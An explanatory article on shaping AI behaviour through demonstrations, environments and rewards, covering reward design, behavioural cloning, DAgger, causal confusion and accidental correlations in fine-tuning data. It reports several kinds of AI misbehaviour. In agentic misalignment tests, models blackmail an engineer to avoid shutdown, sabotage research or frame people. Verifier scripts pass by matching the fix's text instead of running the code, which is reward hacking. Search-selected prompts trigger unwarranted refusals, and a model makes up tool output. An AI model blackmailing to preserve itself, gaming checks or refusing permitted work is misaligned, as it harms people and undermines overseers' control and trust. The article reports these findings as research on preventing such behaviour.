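# Specifying AI behaviour through examples, environments and rewards instead of written rules

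## What does it mean to specify behaviour without writing rules?

Specifying an AI system's behaviour means deciding what the system should do and getting it to do that. In ordinary software, a programmer does both at once by writing instructions that the computer executes. In machine learning the two are separate steps, because a trained network contains no list of instructions that a developer could edit. Its behaviour comes from training on examples and scores, so developers have to use these to convey what they want, and often nobody writes the behaviour down.

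Developers can specify behaviour without written rules in three ways. They can supply demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the desired behaviour. They can design the training environment, which determines the situations the system meets, the actions it can take and what those actions cause. Or they can set a reward, a number that depends on what the system does and that the system is trained to increase. They use these methods to try to convey the intended objective, which is what they want the system to do, whether or not they could state it.

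### A coding agent that fixes bugs

Suppose developers want to turn a language model into a coding agent, a system that takes a bug report, searches a code repository, runs commands and edits files until it has a fix. A rulebook for this job would be hard to write, because "find the cause of the bug" is no use as a rule and even experienced programmers can't list in advance the steps they would take in an unfamiliar repository.

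There is a huge record of bugs that people have already fixed. On the code-hosting site GitHub, programmers propose changes as "pull requests", many of which link to an "issue" describing the problem. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, treats each such pull request as a complete training exercise. The issue is the problem to solve, the code change is an expert's solution, and the tests that came with the change can check anyone else's attempt.

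The researchers started from about 33.3 million pull requests and filtered them down to roughly a million. For each one, a language model separated the changes to the tests from the changes that fixed the bug. A building agent then set up a runnable copy of the repository and wrote a script that reports pass or fail. The script had to report a fail on the buggy version and a pass on the fixed one. This produced 807,693 environments, including some built from pull requests with no linked issue.

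All three channels are present here. The past fixes are demonstrations, but a finished patch leaves out the searching and the failed attempts, so developers also record whole working sessions. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training on full traces of edits, tool calls and test outcomes, so that the model learns the loop of editing, running and testing. The environment consists of the repository, its tools and limits such as the 200 turns per attempt that Chen and colleagues allowed. The model earns the reward by passing the tests.

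The channels overlap more than their definitions suggest. To collect demonstrations in bulk, Chen and colleagues had an existing model attempt the tasks and kept the roughly 500,000 sessions whose final code passed the script and a further quality filter. The same script supplies the reward in one kind of training and helps select the examples in another, so a flaw in it would affect both.

### The same example in notation

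Researchers describe problems of this kind as Markov decision processes. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the coding agent, this includes the issue text, the current files and the commands so far. An *action* is one thing the agent can do, such as an edit or a shell command. The *environment dynamics* give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't change these probabilities once the current state is known. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here zero until the end and then one if the tests pass. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onwards, and the *discount factor* sets how much a later reward counts compared with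 an immediate one.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, write the process as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$: the set of states, the set of actions, the dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the reward function $r(s, a)$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. The policy is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. For an attempt that ends after $T$ actions, the return from step $t$ is

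$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Even the discount factor $\gamma$ helps specify behaviour. Suppose the only reward is a 1 at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fix that takes 20 actions has a return of about 0.83 from the start, and one that takes 200 actions has about 0.14. Training will therefore push towards short fixes, even though nobody wrote a rule preferring them. With $\gamma = 1$, this preference disappears. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models use 1, and that developers who want shorter outputs usually adjust the reward instead.

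The environment's part is easiest to see in the probability of a whole trajectory, the sequence $\tau$ of states and actions in one attempt. In the textbook treatment by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, with the letters changed to match those above, it is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, which for the coding agent is the choice of bugs and repositories. Expected return is an average over trajectories, weighted by their probability, so a trajectory that cannot occur in training adds nothing to it. If no training repository contains a file of customer passwords, the reward that the function would assign to leaking one has no effect on expected return.

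The tuple does not include demonstrations, which are trajectories produced by someone else. They influence the policy through a different training objective, described below.

A language model is usually described at the level of single tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. For a coding agent, the dynamics also append the output of the commands it runs.

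### What developers want, supply and get

The intended objective, the signal and the learned policy are different things that are easy to confuse. The developers' intended objective is that the bug is fixed, nothing else breaks, and a maintainer would accept the code. The signal they supply consists of recorded sessions, a collection of repositories and the results of a test script. The learned policy is a network with tendencies, some of which may show up only in repositories that nobody tried.

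Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the three apart in a formal definition. The problem of reward design, as they state it, is to find

$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R} \; S\big(L(E, R),\, I\big).$$

$I$ is an instruction that expresses the intended behaviour, $E$ is the environment and $R$ is a candidate reward function. $L$ is the learning algorithm, which takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. $S$ scores how well that policy's behaviour matches the instruction. $R$ appears only as an input to $L$, so on this definition a reward function is good if training on it produces the right behaviour, regardless of how sensible it looks.

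One of their tasks asks a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it gently to a target. They compared their own method with Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes reward code and revises it in the light of numerical statistics. Under Eureka's reward the humanoid threw the package. It did reach the target. Across four humanoid tasks the two methods had comparable success rates, but Eureka's policies scored lower on following the instruction. (That score deserves some caution too: it came from GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy on a five-point scale. In practice $S$ is one more measurement that can miss things.)

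Chen and colleagues found the same gap while building their coding environments. The agent building an environment had to write a script that could tell the buggy version of the code from the fixed one, but a script can do this by searching the source file for the text of the fix, without running any code. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that told the versions apart in 85.00% of cases, which fell to 77.81% after a detector removed the scripts that never ran the code. If passing had earned a reward, the removed scripts would have been examples of reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way that does not serve the intended objective.

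A policy can go wrong in two ways. The signal may not match the objective, as when the tests accept a bad fix. Or the signal may be right on every training task, but the network learns something else that happened to work on all of them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Inverse Reward Design* that a reward function is best treated as evidence of what its designer wants. Designers choose a reward with particular training situations in mind and make sure that it leads to the right behaviour there, so it may be a poor guide to what they would want in unfamiliar situations.

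### Why not write it down?

Some behaviour is much easier to recognise than to describe. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) used Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The craft is hard to fly, so people also struggle to give good demonstrations, but anyone watching a video can see whether it is level or nearly still. The researchers had a person label about 400 frames for each condition of this kind, trained a classifier on the labels, and used its output as the reward for learning simple manoeuvres. The person then flew the craft by choosing among previews of those manoeuvres.

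Eight episodes flown this way, which took about 15 minutes of the person's time, were enough to train a policy that landed successfully in over 90% of episodes. When the person instead spent the 15 minutes comparing randomly selected clips, only one training run in three succeeded. In the other two, the craft learned to hover because the clips did not give the person an informative choice. The evidence comes from one game and a handful of runs, and the comparison leaves out about another hour spent defining the manoeuvres. Still, it is a clear example of someone conveying a behaviour that they could neither program nor perform unaided.

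A more basic reason is that developers who write rules still need examples, environments and rewards, because a written rule has to be turned into training signals before it changes the model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It is a model specification, a document that describes how a language model should behave. Anthropic says Claude uses it to construct training data: material for learning the constitution itself, conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. The responses are examples, the conversations are environments to train in, and the rankings can supply a reward. Anthropic also warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the document.

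A developer can put a rule in the prompt instead of training the model to follow it, but this works only if the model has already been trained to follow instructions.

Writing is still useful. Anthropic grants that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for especially high stakes. It argues against relying on rules throughout because they can apply badly in situations nobody anticipated. In a March 2026 account of its Model Spec, OpenAI stresses that users, researchers and policymakers can read the document. Nobody will read the coding agent's specification that way, because the *SWE-Universe* scripts average 28 lines each and total about 23 million lines.

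### Where the channels enter language-model training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. This gives it broad knowledge but no particular inclination to do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning comes next: further training to reproduce example responses. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example response and $P_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, training maximises

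$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

which rises as the model assigns more probability to each token of the example, given the tokens before it. This is the main entry point for demonstrations.

The choice of which parts of a demonstration to train on affects what the model learns. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, computes the objective only on the model's responses, so the model learns what to do next. Chen and colleagues trained on the full text of their 500,000 sessions during mid-training, a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, so their model also learned to predict what the repository and the tools would return.

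In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model produces its own responses and a grader scores them. With a single reward at the end and $\gamma = 1$, the objective is

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The important change from fine-tuning is that the model generates $y$, rather than $y$ coming from a dataset, so training can reinforce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. For an agent, $y$ spans many turns, with the environment's replies in between.

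Published accounts from 2026 follow this outline with some variations. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to make the open Olmo 3 models, lists pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an objective check such as a test script. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one reinforcement learning stage that covers software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and chat together. Its developers also varied the harness, the software through which the model reaches its tools, so that the model would not overfit to any one harness. Varying the environment in this way serves the same purpose as a rule like "don't depend on the details of your tools". For prompts with no clear right answer, the Arcee Trinity developers use a learned reward model, a network trained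 to score responses.

Developers can use a model specification at several of these points. Besides the conversations and rankings already mentioned, they can generate documents in the style of pretraining text. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes experiments with fictional stories and with documents that directly discuss who Claude is. One of these experiments then used a small set of chat transcripts, only to get the model used to the format of a conversation. Developers can also use the specification after training to evaluate a model's behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of evaluations for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec.

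### Identification and enforcement

If the coding agent finishes training and passes every test on every training task, the objective "fix the bug" explains that record. Where the tests are sound, so does "make the script report a pass". The question of identification is whether anyone can tell from the signal which objective it was meant to convey. It arises both for the network during training and for a person who inspects the data afterwards. In some cases no amount of further data would settle it, which theorists call partial identifiability.

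Enforcement is a separate difficulty. Even developers who know exactly what they want need the agent to keep to it in a repository that has no tests, and they need a way to notice and correct the agent when it doesn't. This is harder without written rules, because a reviewer has no clause to point to and must first work out what standard half a million recorded sessions and a set of test scripts conveyed.

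## How do demonstrations convey behaviour, and how does copying them fail?

The most direct way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation, then lets the policy act on its predictions. It needs no reward function, and the policy does not act until training is over. Training is therefore safe and takes few resources, but it does not expose the policy to the consequences of its own mistakes.

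### Behavioural cloning step by step

Developers start by collecting state-action pairs. For the coding agent, each pair is the state at one moment of a session and the demonstrator's next command or edit. A session of 100 steps gives 100 pairs.

Next they choose a class of policies $\Pi$, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, and search it for the policy that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. For $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, this means minimising the negative log-likelihood:

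$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} -\log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i).$$

A demonstrated action adds about 0.1 to the sum if the policy gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore mainly pushes the policy to raise the probability of demonstrated actions it rates as unlikely.

Finally, developers deploy the policy, which now chooses every action itself.

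Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Apart from averaging, the sum above is the fine-tuning objective $J_{\text{SFT}}$ with its sign reversed, so minimising the sum maximises $J_{\text{SFT}}$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this loss is also the basis of language modelling in general. Pretraining therefore fits the description too, and the demonstrators are everyone who wrote the training text.

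The recorded pairs contain no mark of which parts of the state mattered or what the action was for. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a driver who crosses a city as fast as possible. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which is no help at a junction that the driver never visited. (Inverse reinforcement learning would instead try to infer what the driver was after, such as roads with higher speed limits.)

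### How small errors compound

The policy is trained only on states from the demonstrator's runs, but after deployment, the states it encounters depend on its own earlier actions. One bad edit can leave a repository in a state that appears in no demonstration, and the policy then has to choose its next action without a relevant example. Researchers call this mismatch *covariate shift*.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage it can do. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the $T$ steps of the expert's runs. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$. The bound takes three steps to derive:

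1. Imagine the policy watching an expert's run and choosing an action at each step without carrying it out. The probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is $T\epsilon$.
2. If it never disagrees, it would have done exactly what the expert did, at exactly the same cost.
3. If it does disagree, $\epsilon$ puts no limit on what follows, because $\epsilon$ only covers states that the expert reaches. At worst the policy pays 1 at every step where the expert would have paid 0, which adds $T$.

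Multiplying the chance of a disagreement by the worst it can cost gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{\star}) + \epsilon T^2,$$

where $\pi^{\star}$ is the expert's policy. Take an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a task of $T = 100$ steps. The policy has up to a 10% chance of departing from the expert somewhere, and a departure can cost up to 100, so the expected extra cost is up to 10. If each error cost only the step on which it happened, errors would grow linearly and the extra cost would be $\epsilon T = 0.1$. Doubling the task to 200 steps, the limit that Chen and colleagues set for their coding agent, raises the quadratic figure to 40 and the linear one to just 0.2.

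This worst case can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula from Kääriäinen for a predictor that has to use its own previous output as input. The formula applies when each wrong item makes the next one wrong, until a second error happens to flip the sequence back. A predictor that is wrong once in a thousand items when given the correct previous item would then make about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100.

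### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Collecting more demonstrations helps little if they all look alike. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a person's steering. When they trained it only on the person's laps, it didn't improve with more data. The laps were nearly all the same, and a driver who stays on the track never shows how to get back to the middle from the edge.

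Their alternative, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. It begins with ordinary cloning. The learned policy then drives, and the researchers record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The expert says what they would have done in each state. The researchers add these corrections to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it and repeat the cycle. In the kart game, with one lap of about 1,000 data points per cycle, the policy no longer fell off the track after 15 cycles.

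The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of $T$ with a quantity $u$:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{\star}) + u T \epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any policy in the class achieves on the states collected over $N$ cycles, and $O(1)$ does not grow with $T$. If the expert can always recover with at most 1 added to the total, then $u = 1$, and with $\epsilon_N = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ the main term is 0.1, the same as the linear figure from before. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the main term can again grow quadratically. For example, corrections can teach a coding agent to undo a bad edit, but not to restore a deleted database that has no backup.

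The learner also has to match the expert over a wider range of states than before, so $\epsilon_N$ may be larger than the original $\epsilon$.

How much DAgger helps depends on how strongly actions affect later states. In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player had no examples of what to do when right up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger collected those examples and did much better. The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where the program read words letter by letter and used its guess at the previous letter as a clue. Accuracy was 83.6% after training with correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger. The image of the current letter held most of the information, so a wrong guess did limited harm to the next one.

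DAgger requires an expert who is available throughout training and can judge situations they would not have got into themselves. Gammelli and colleagues describe a less demanding variant. The agent estimates its own confidence and asks for a demonstration only when the estimate falls below a threshold, though the expert can also choose to step in.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic factor

The $\epsilon T^2$ bound led many researchers to conclude that plain cloning was inherently worse than interactive methods on long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that this is too pessimistic under certain conditions. Their result for a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same state, is that with probability at least $1 - \delta$

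$$J(\pi^{\star}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$J$ is now expected reward rather than cost, so the expert's $J$ comes first. $R$ is the largest total reward available in a run, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. If the only reward is a 1 for passing the tests at the end, $R$ is 1 and the formula doesn't depend on the session length $T$, but if every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly with $T$.

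The improvement comes from replacing step 1 of the derivation above, which adds up $T$ separate chances of disagreeing. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance of any disagreement in a whole run, and show that minimising the log loss keeps this chance low. In the worked example, this chance was 10% for 100 steps. At 200 steps, the older argument lets it rise to 20%, so the extra cost rises from 10 to 40. Under the new conditions, the same number of demonstrations, each twice as long, still guarantees 10%, so the extra cost rises only from 10 to 20.

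The result requires that the class $\Pi$ contain the expert's policy and that its policies use the same parameters at every step, so that the class doesn't grow with the length of the task. Transformers, the networks behind language models, share parameters in this way. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general in this setting.

The quadratic factor can come back if either of the other conditions fails. When the expert's actions are partly random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, even if the learner can question the expert. The number grows only linearly if single actions make little difference to the total reward. When no policy in the class matches the expert, the remaining per-step error is multiplied by $T^2$ in the worst case.

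The experiments fit this picture. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. Its shortfall did not grow with longer runs in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did grow in a language task where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, because longer strings require a more complex policy.

It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to language models. Human demonstrators vary, and nobody can check whether a network could represent all of them. When an existing model produced the demonstrations, as with the coding sessions from Chen and colleagues, a similar network can plausibly match it. But language models usually sample their actions, so the expert is not deterministic.

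### Causal confusion: when extra information makes the imitator worse

Besides reaching unfamiliar states, an imitator can also choose its actions for the wrong reasons from the start. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same human driver. The first receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the second drives better on the road despite having less information, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

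This mistake can be hard to detect from the error rate on recorded driving. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver brakes once in every 1,000 video frames, for 20 frames at a time. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and on the first frame afterwards, when the light is still on. It is right on the other 998 frames, so its error rate is 0.002. But a car that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because only braking turns the light on.

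The two cars are a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in the driving environment of the video game GTA V. Those researchers trained two identical networks on the same overhead view, one of which also received the car's recent path:

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
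| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted the driver's actions better but drove worse. The collision figures vary a lot, but it did worse on all three driving measures. A car's recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing the same thing, so repeating the last action is a good way to predict what they will do next.

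De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately. They added the previous action to the imitator's input in standard control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The imitators with the symbol either needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator with the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played. Testing a cloned policy on held-out demonstrations therefore doesn't catch this failure, because the misleading correlation holds in those demonstrations too.

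The way to fix this is to break the correlation between the brake light and braking. Switching the light on and off doesn't change when the driver brakes, so the light can't be the cause. The researchers train a single network to act under each of the $2^n$ possible assumptions about which of its $n$ inputs matter. They then find the states where these assumptions lead to the most different actions and ask the expert about those. If no expert is available, they run the network in the environment under different assumptions and compare the rewards. They report needing far fewer questions than DAgger, which also breaks the correlation, but only as the learner happens to run into cases such as a pedestrian ahead with the light off.

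Later work questioned how far this method scales. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues worked in simplified environments with a misleading input added by hand. It addresses only the common case of imitators that copy the previous action, and its method needs no access to the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues use control over the starting state to work out which inputs to hide, without questioning an expert or using a reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, but they tested it on only two simple control systems.

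### The demonstrator's mistakes and hidden information

Even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person or program it copies. All the guarantees above are relative to the demonstrator's performance, which may be poor.

Some of the clearest examples come from Tülu 3, an open language model whose developers at the research institute Ai2 released all of its training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that its fine-tuning data included many ordinary questions answered with fiction. One question, about how to get a child interested in reading, was answered with a story about a boy called Alex. The trained model also answers ordinary questions with fiction. When the researchers resampled examples of this behaviour, the model wrote in a literary style about 8% of the time.

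Developers can repair this kind of failure by removing the bad examples, if they can recognise them. When a reward is available, Gammelli and colleagues suggest keeping only the highest-scoring demonstrations or giving better actions more weight in the loss. Developers can also keep every demonstration and label it with the score it achieved. The policy then learns what both good and bad attempts look like, and developers ask it for a high score at deployment.

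A demonstrator who knows something that the learner cannot see causes a different problem. Suppose a programmer fixes bugs with the help of a private server log. Half the time the log points to the cache, and half the time to the database, but the issue text and the code look the same in both cases. The programmer is always right. The imitator learns to choose each fix half the time, because that is the best prediction from what it can see. In general, if $h$ is the hidden information, cloning converges on

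$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \sum_h P(h \mid s)\, \pi^{\star}(a \mid s, h),$$

which is the expert's behaviour averaged over everything the expert might have known. More demonstrations only make the average more exact. Once the imitator has edited the cache, the session also looks like the ones in which the cache really was at fault, so it will carry on as if it had seen the log.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the effect of each action, while the learner received only features of the screen. The best player trained with DAgger covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Ross and colleagues did not test how much of the shortfall came from the hidden information and how much from the simple classifiers they used.

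Language models can copy the use of a tool they don't have. Murray and colleagues found that 65% of the answers in one mathematics dataset, which accounts for 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning mix, use the Python algebra package sympy. Tülu 3 cannot run sympy, but it writes the code anyway and sometimes makes up the output, which is often wrong.

If demonstrators rely on a log or tool that the learner lacks, developers can give the learner access to it or have the demonstrators work without it. Demonstrators can also show how to find the missing information, for example by asking the user for the log before editing anything.

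### Accidental correlations in fine-tuning data

Tülu 3 is more likely to use sympy when a prompt contains LaTeX, the typesetting code for mathematical formulas. In the dataset from which it learned to use sympy, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to mathematics problems from other sources without changing their content, the model's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell.

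They call the general phenomenon *chunky post-training*. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a chunk often share a topic, format or phrasing, and the model may learn to use these features to decide which behaviour to produce. As with the brake light, the feature predicts the demonstrated response without being the reason for it. Here, though, the correlation comes from how developers assembled the data, not from the demonstrator's earlier actions.

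The researchers traced such cues with a tool called TURF, which uses a language model to describe ten features of every prompt and ten of every response in the training data. Given a bad answer, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response features and counts the features their prompts share. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answers in code when a request uses formal language. In 831 of the 1,000 matches for this behaviour, the prompt had highly formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

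Very few examples can be enough to teach a model a behaviour. Only 220 of roughly 940,000 training prompts teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, but the model sometimes generates claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data to test whether the data caused the behaviour or was only correlated with it. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches Tülu 3 to push back against false premises. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is to say that they didn't invent it. The finished model also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The retrained models made this error less often when the researchers removed some of the false-premise questions, and also when they added questions of the same form with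 true premises. Every version still rejected false claims over 90% of the time.

Adding the true cases is the more useful fix because it keeps the lesson while removing the shortcut. The wording "When did X invent Y?" no longer predicts a denial, so the model has to use what it knows about X and Y. Covering more cases in the dataset breaks a misleading correlation, just as switching the brake light on and off does in the car example.

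Effects like these can distort benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which require very short answers. The rewritten questions did not specify a format, but the model's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The rewriting barely affected Qwen2-7B, a model from a different developer.

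To see whether commercial models have similar problems, the researchers built an automated search called SURF. It combines prompt features such as "asks for a yes or no answer" into new prompts, uses a language model to score how badly each response goes wrong, and reuses the features that produced the worst responses. One failure they found is easy to reproduce by hand. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. Small changes in wording made a large difference. In 20 attempts each, the model always said no to "Is 2+5=7?" and never to "Isn't 2+5=7?".

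For several models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 75 prompts that the search returned for one test led to an unwarranted refusal. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 1%. The search selected prompts that caused failures, so these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. The failures persisted when the researchers reworded the top prompts and sampled each version 100 times, with rates generally in the tens of percent. Because these models' training data is private, the link between their failures and accidental correlations is an inference from Tülu 3.

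Not every correlation in the data turns into behaviour. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted false cues in 10% or 90% of the examples for several tasks and compared three training methods. The models often, but not always, did worse when more examples contained false cues, and no method was best in every case.

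Later training and larger models do not reliably remove the cues. Murray and colleagues followed several cues through Tülu 3's training and found that preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, in ways they could not predict. The sympy habit survived reinforcement learning on mathematics. Similar cues appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

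When Murray and colleagues gave the Claude models the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them, which describe the intended behaviour at length, the failures became much rarer but did not disappear. The description may be responsible, but part of the effect could come from the extra length. In a separate test on Tülu 3, putting almost any earlier conversation before the question made the false denials less common, even when that conversation contained only more denials.

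## Do models learn better when examples come with reasons or a written description?

A demonstration doesn't show why the demonstrator acted, so the imitator may tie the behaviour to an irrelevant detail, such as a dashboard light or a turn of phrase. One remedy is to put the reason into the training data. Developers can write it into each example response, or train the model on documents that describe the intended behaviour before it sees any examples. Several teams tested these methods in 2026. Both often help, sometimes a great deal, but later training can easily undo the benefit of the documents.

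### Boxed answers outside mathematics

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the first idea on a deliberately trivial habit. They wanted Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to put its final answer to every question in a box. They fine-tuned it on worked mathematics solutions with boxed answers, then asked it for gift ideas, facts and technical instructions. It boxed only 10.3% of these answers. The model had learned to box answers in mathematics, which fits the examples as well as boxing every answer does.

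They then prefaced every training response with one sentence saying that the writer always boxes the final answer. With this addition, the model boxed 94.5% of its answers to questions outside mathematics.

The sentence seems to work because once the model has written that it always boxes its answers, it tends to continue consistently. To test whether the model needed any training on the boxes themselves, the researchers left the boxed answers out of the fine-tuning loss. The model still boxed 97.4% of its answers. The habit also transferred when the sentence's position in the response varied.

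In one control, the researchers replaced the reason with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes, and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. They have no explanation for this. With other irrelevant sentences, the model boxed between 21.5% and 62.5%, so the stated reason clearly adds something, but simply comparing training with and without it would have overstated its effect.

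De la Fuente and Conmy also trained a slightly newer model to give weight to animal suffering. GPT-4.1 wrote the training examples, which gave advice on subjects such as food, pest control and pets. One version spelled out the concern for animals, while the other kept the recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons for them. The model trained on the first version showed more concern for animals on new prompts and still answered a programming question normally. Both versions contained reasons, so this is evidence that the choice of reason matters.

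### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The boxing experiment was a small imitation of work at Anthropic. In tests of "agentic misalignment", a model acts as an autonomous agent and could serve its goal or prevent its replacement by doing something unethical. In one scenario, it discovers that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could blackmail the engineer. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such opportunities an average of 22% of the time across three tests.

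In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the most direct fix. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, roughly 30 million tokens, in which the assistant behaved correctly in generated scenarios much like the tests. The rate fell only to 15%.

They then generated responses with an added instruction in the system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed the instruction before training. As before, they kept only responses in which the assistant behaved correctly, but these were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on the best version of this data cut the rate to about 3%, and increasing the amount to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

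The two datasets differ in how much reasoning the assistant gives. In one transcript from the plain set, an assistant that assesses damaged ships briefly explains that it won't sabotage a competing system because doing so would compromise its integrity. In a transcript from the better set, the assistant considers its duty not to falsify records, acknowledges that the staff have a fair complaint, and proposes to raise it through proper channels.

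If a model trains on near-copies of a test, a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned only to handle that kind of test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one conversation, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval. The assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did better overall on a broader, older set of automated alignment tests.

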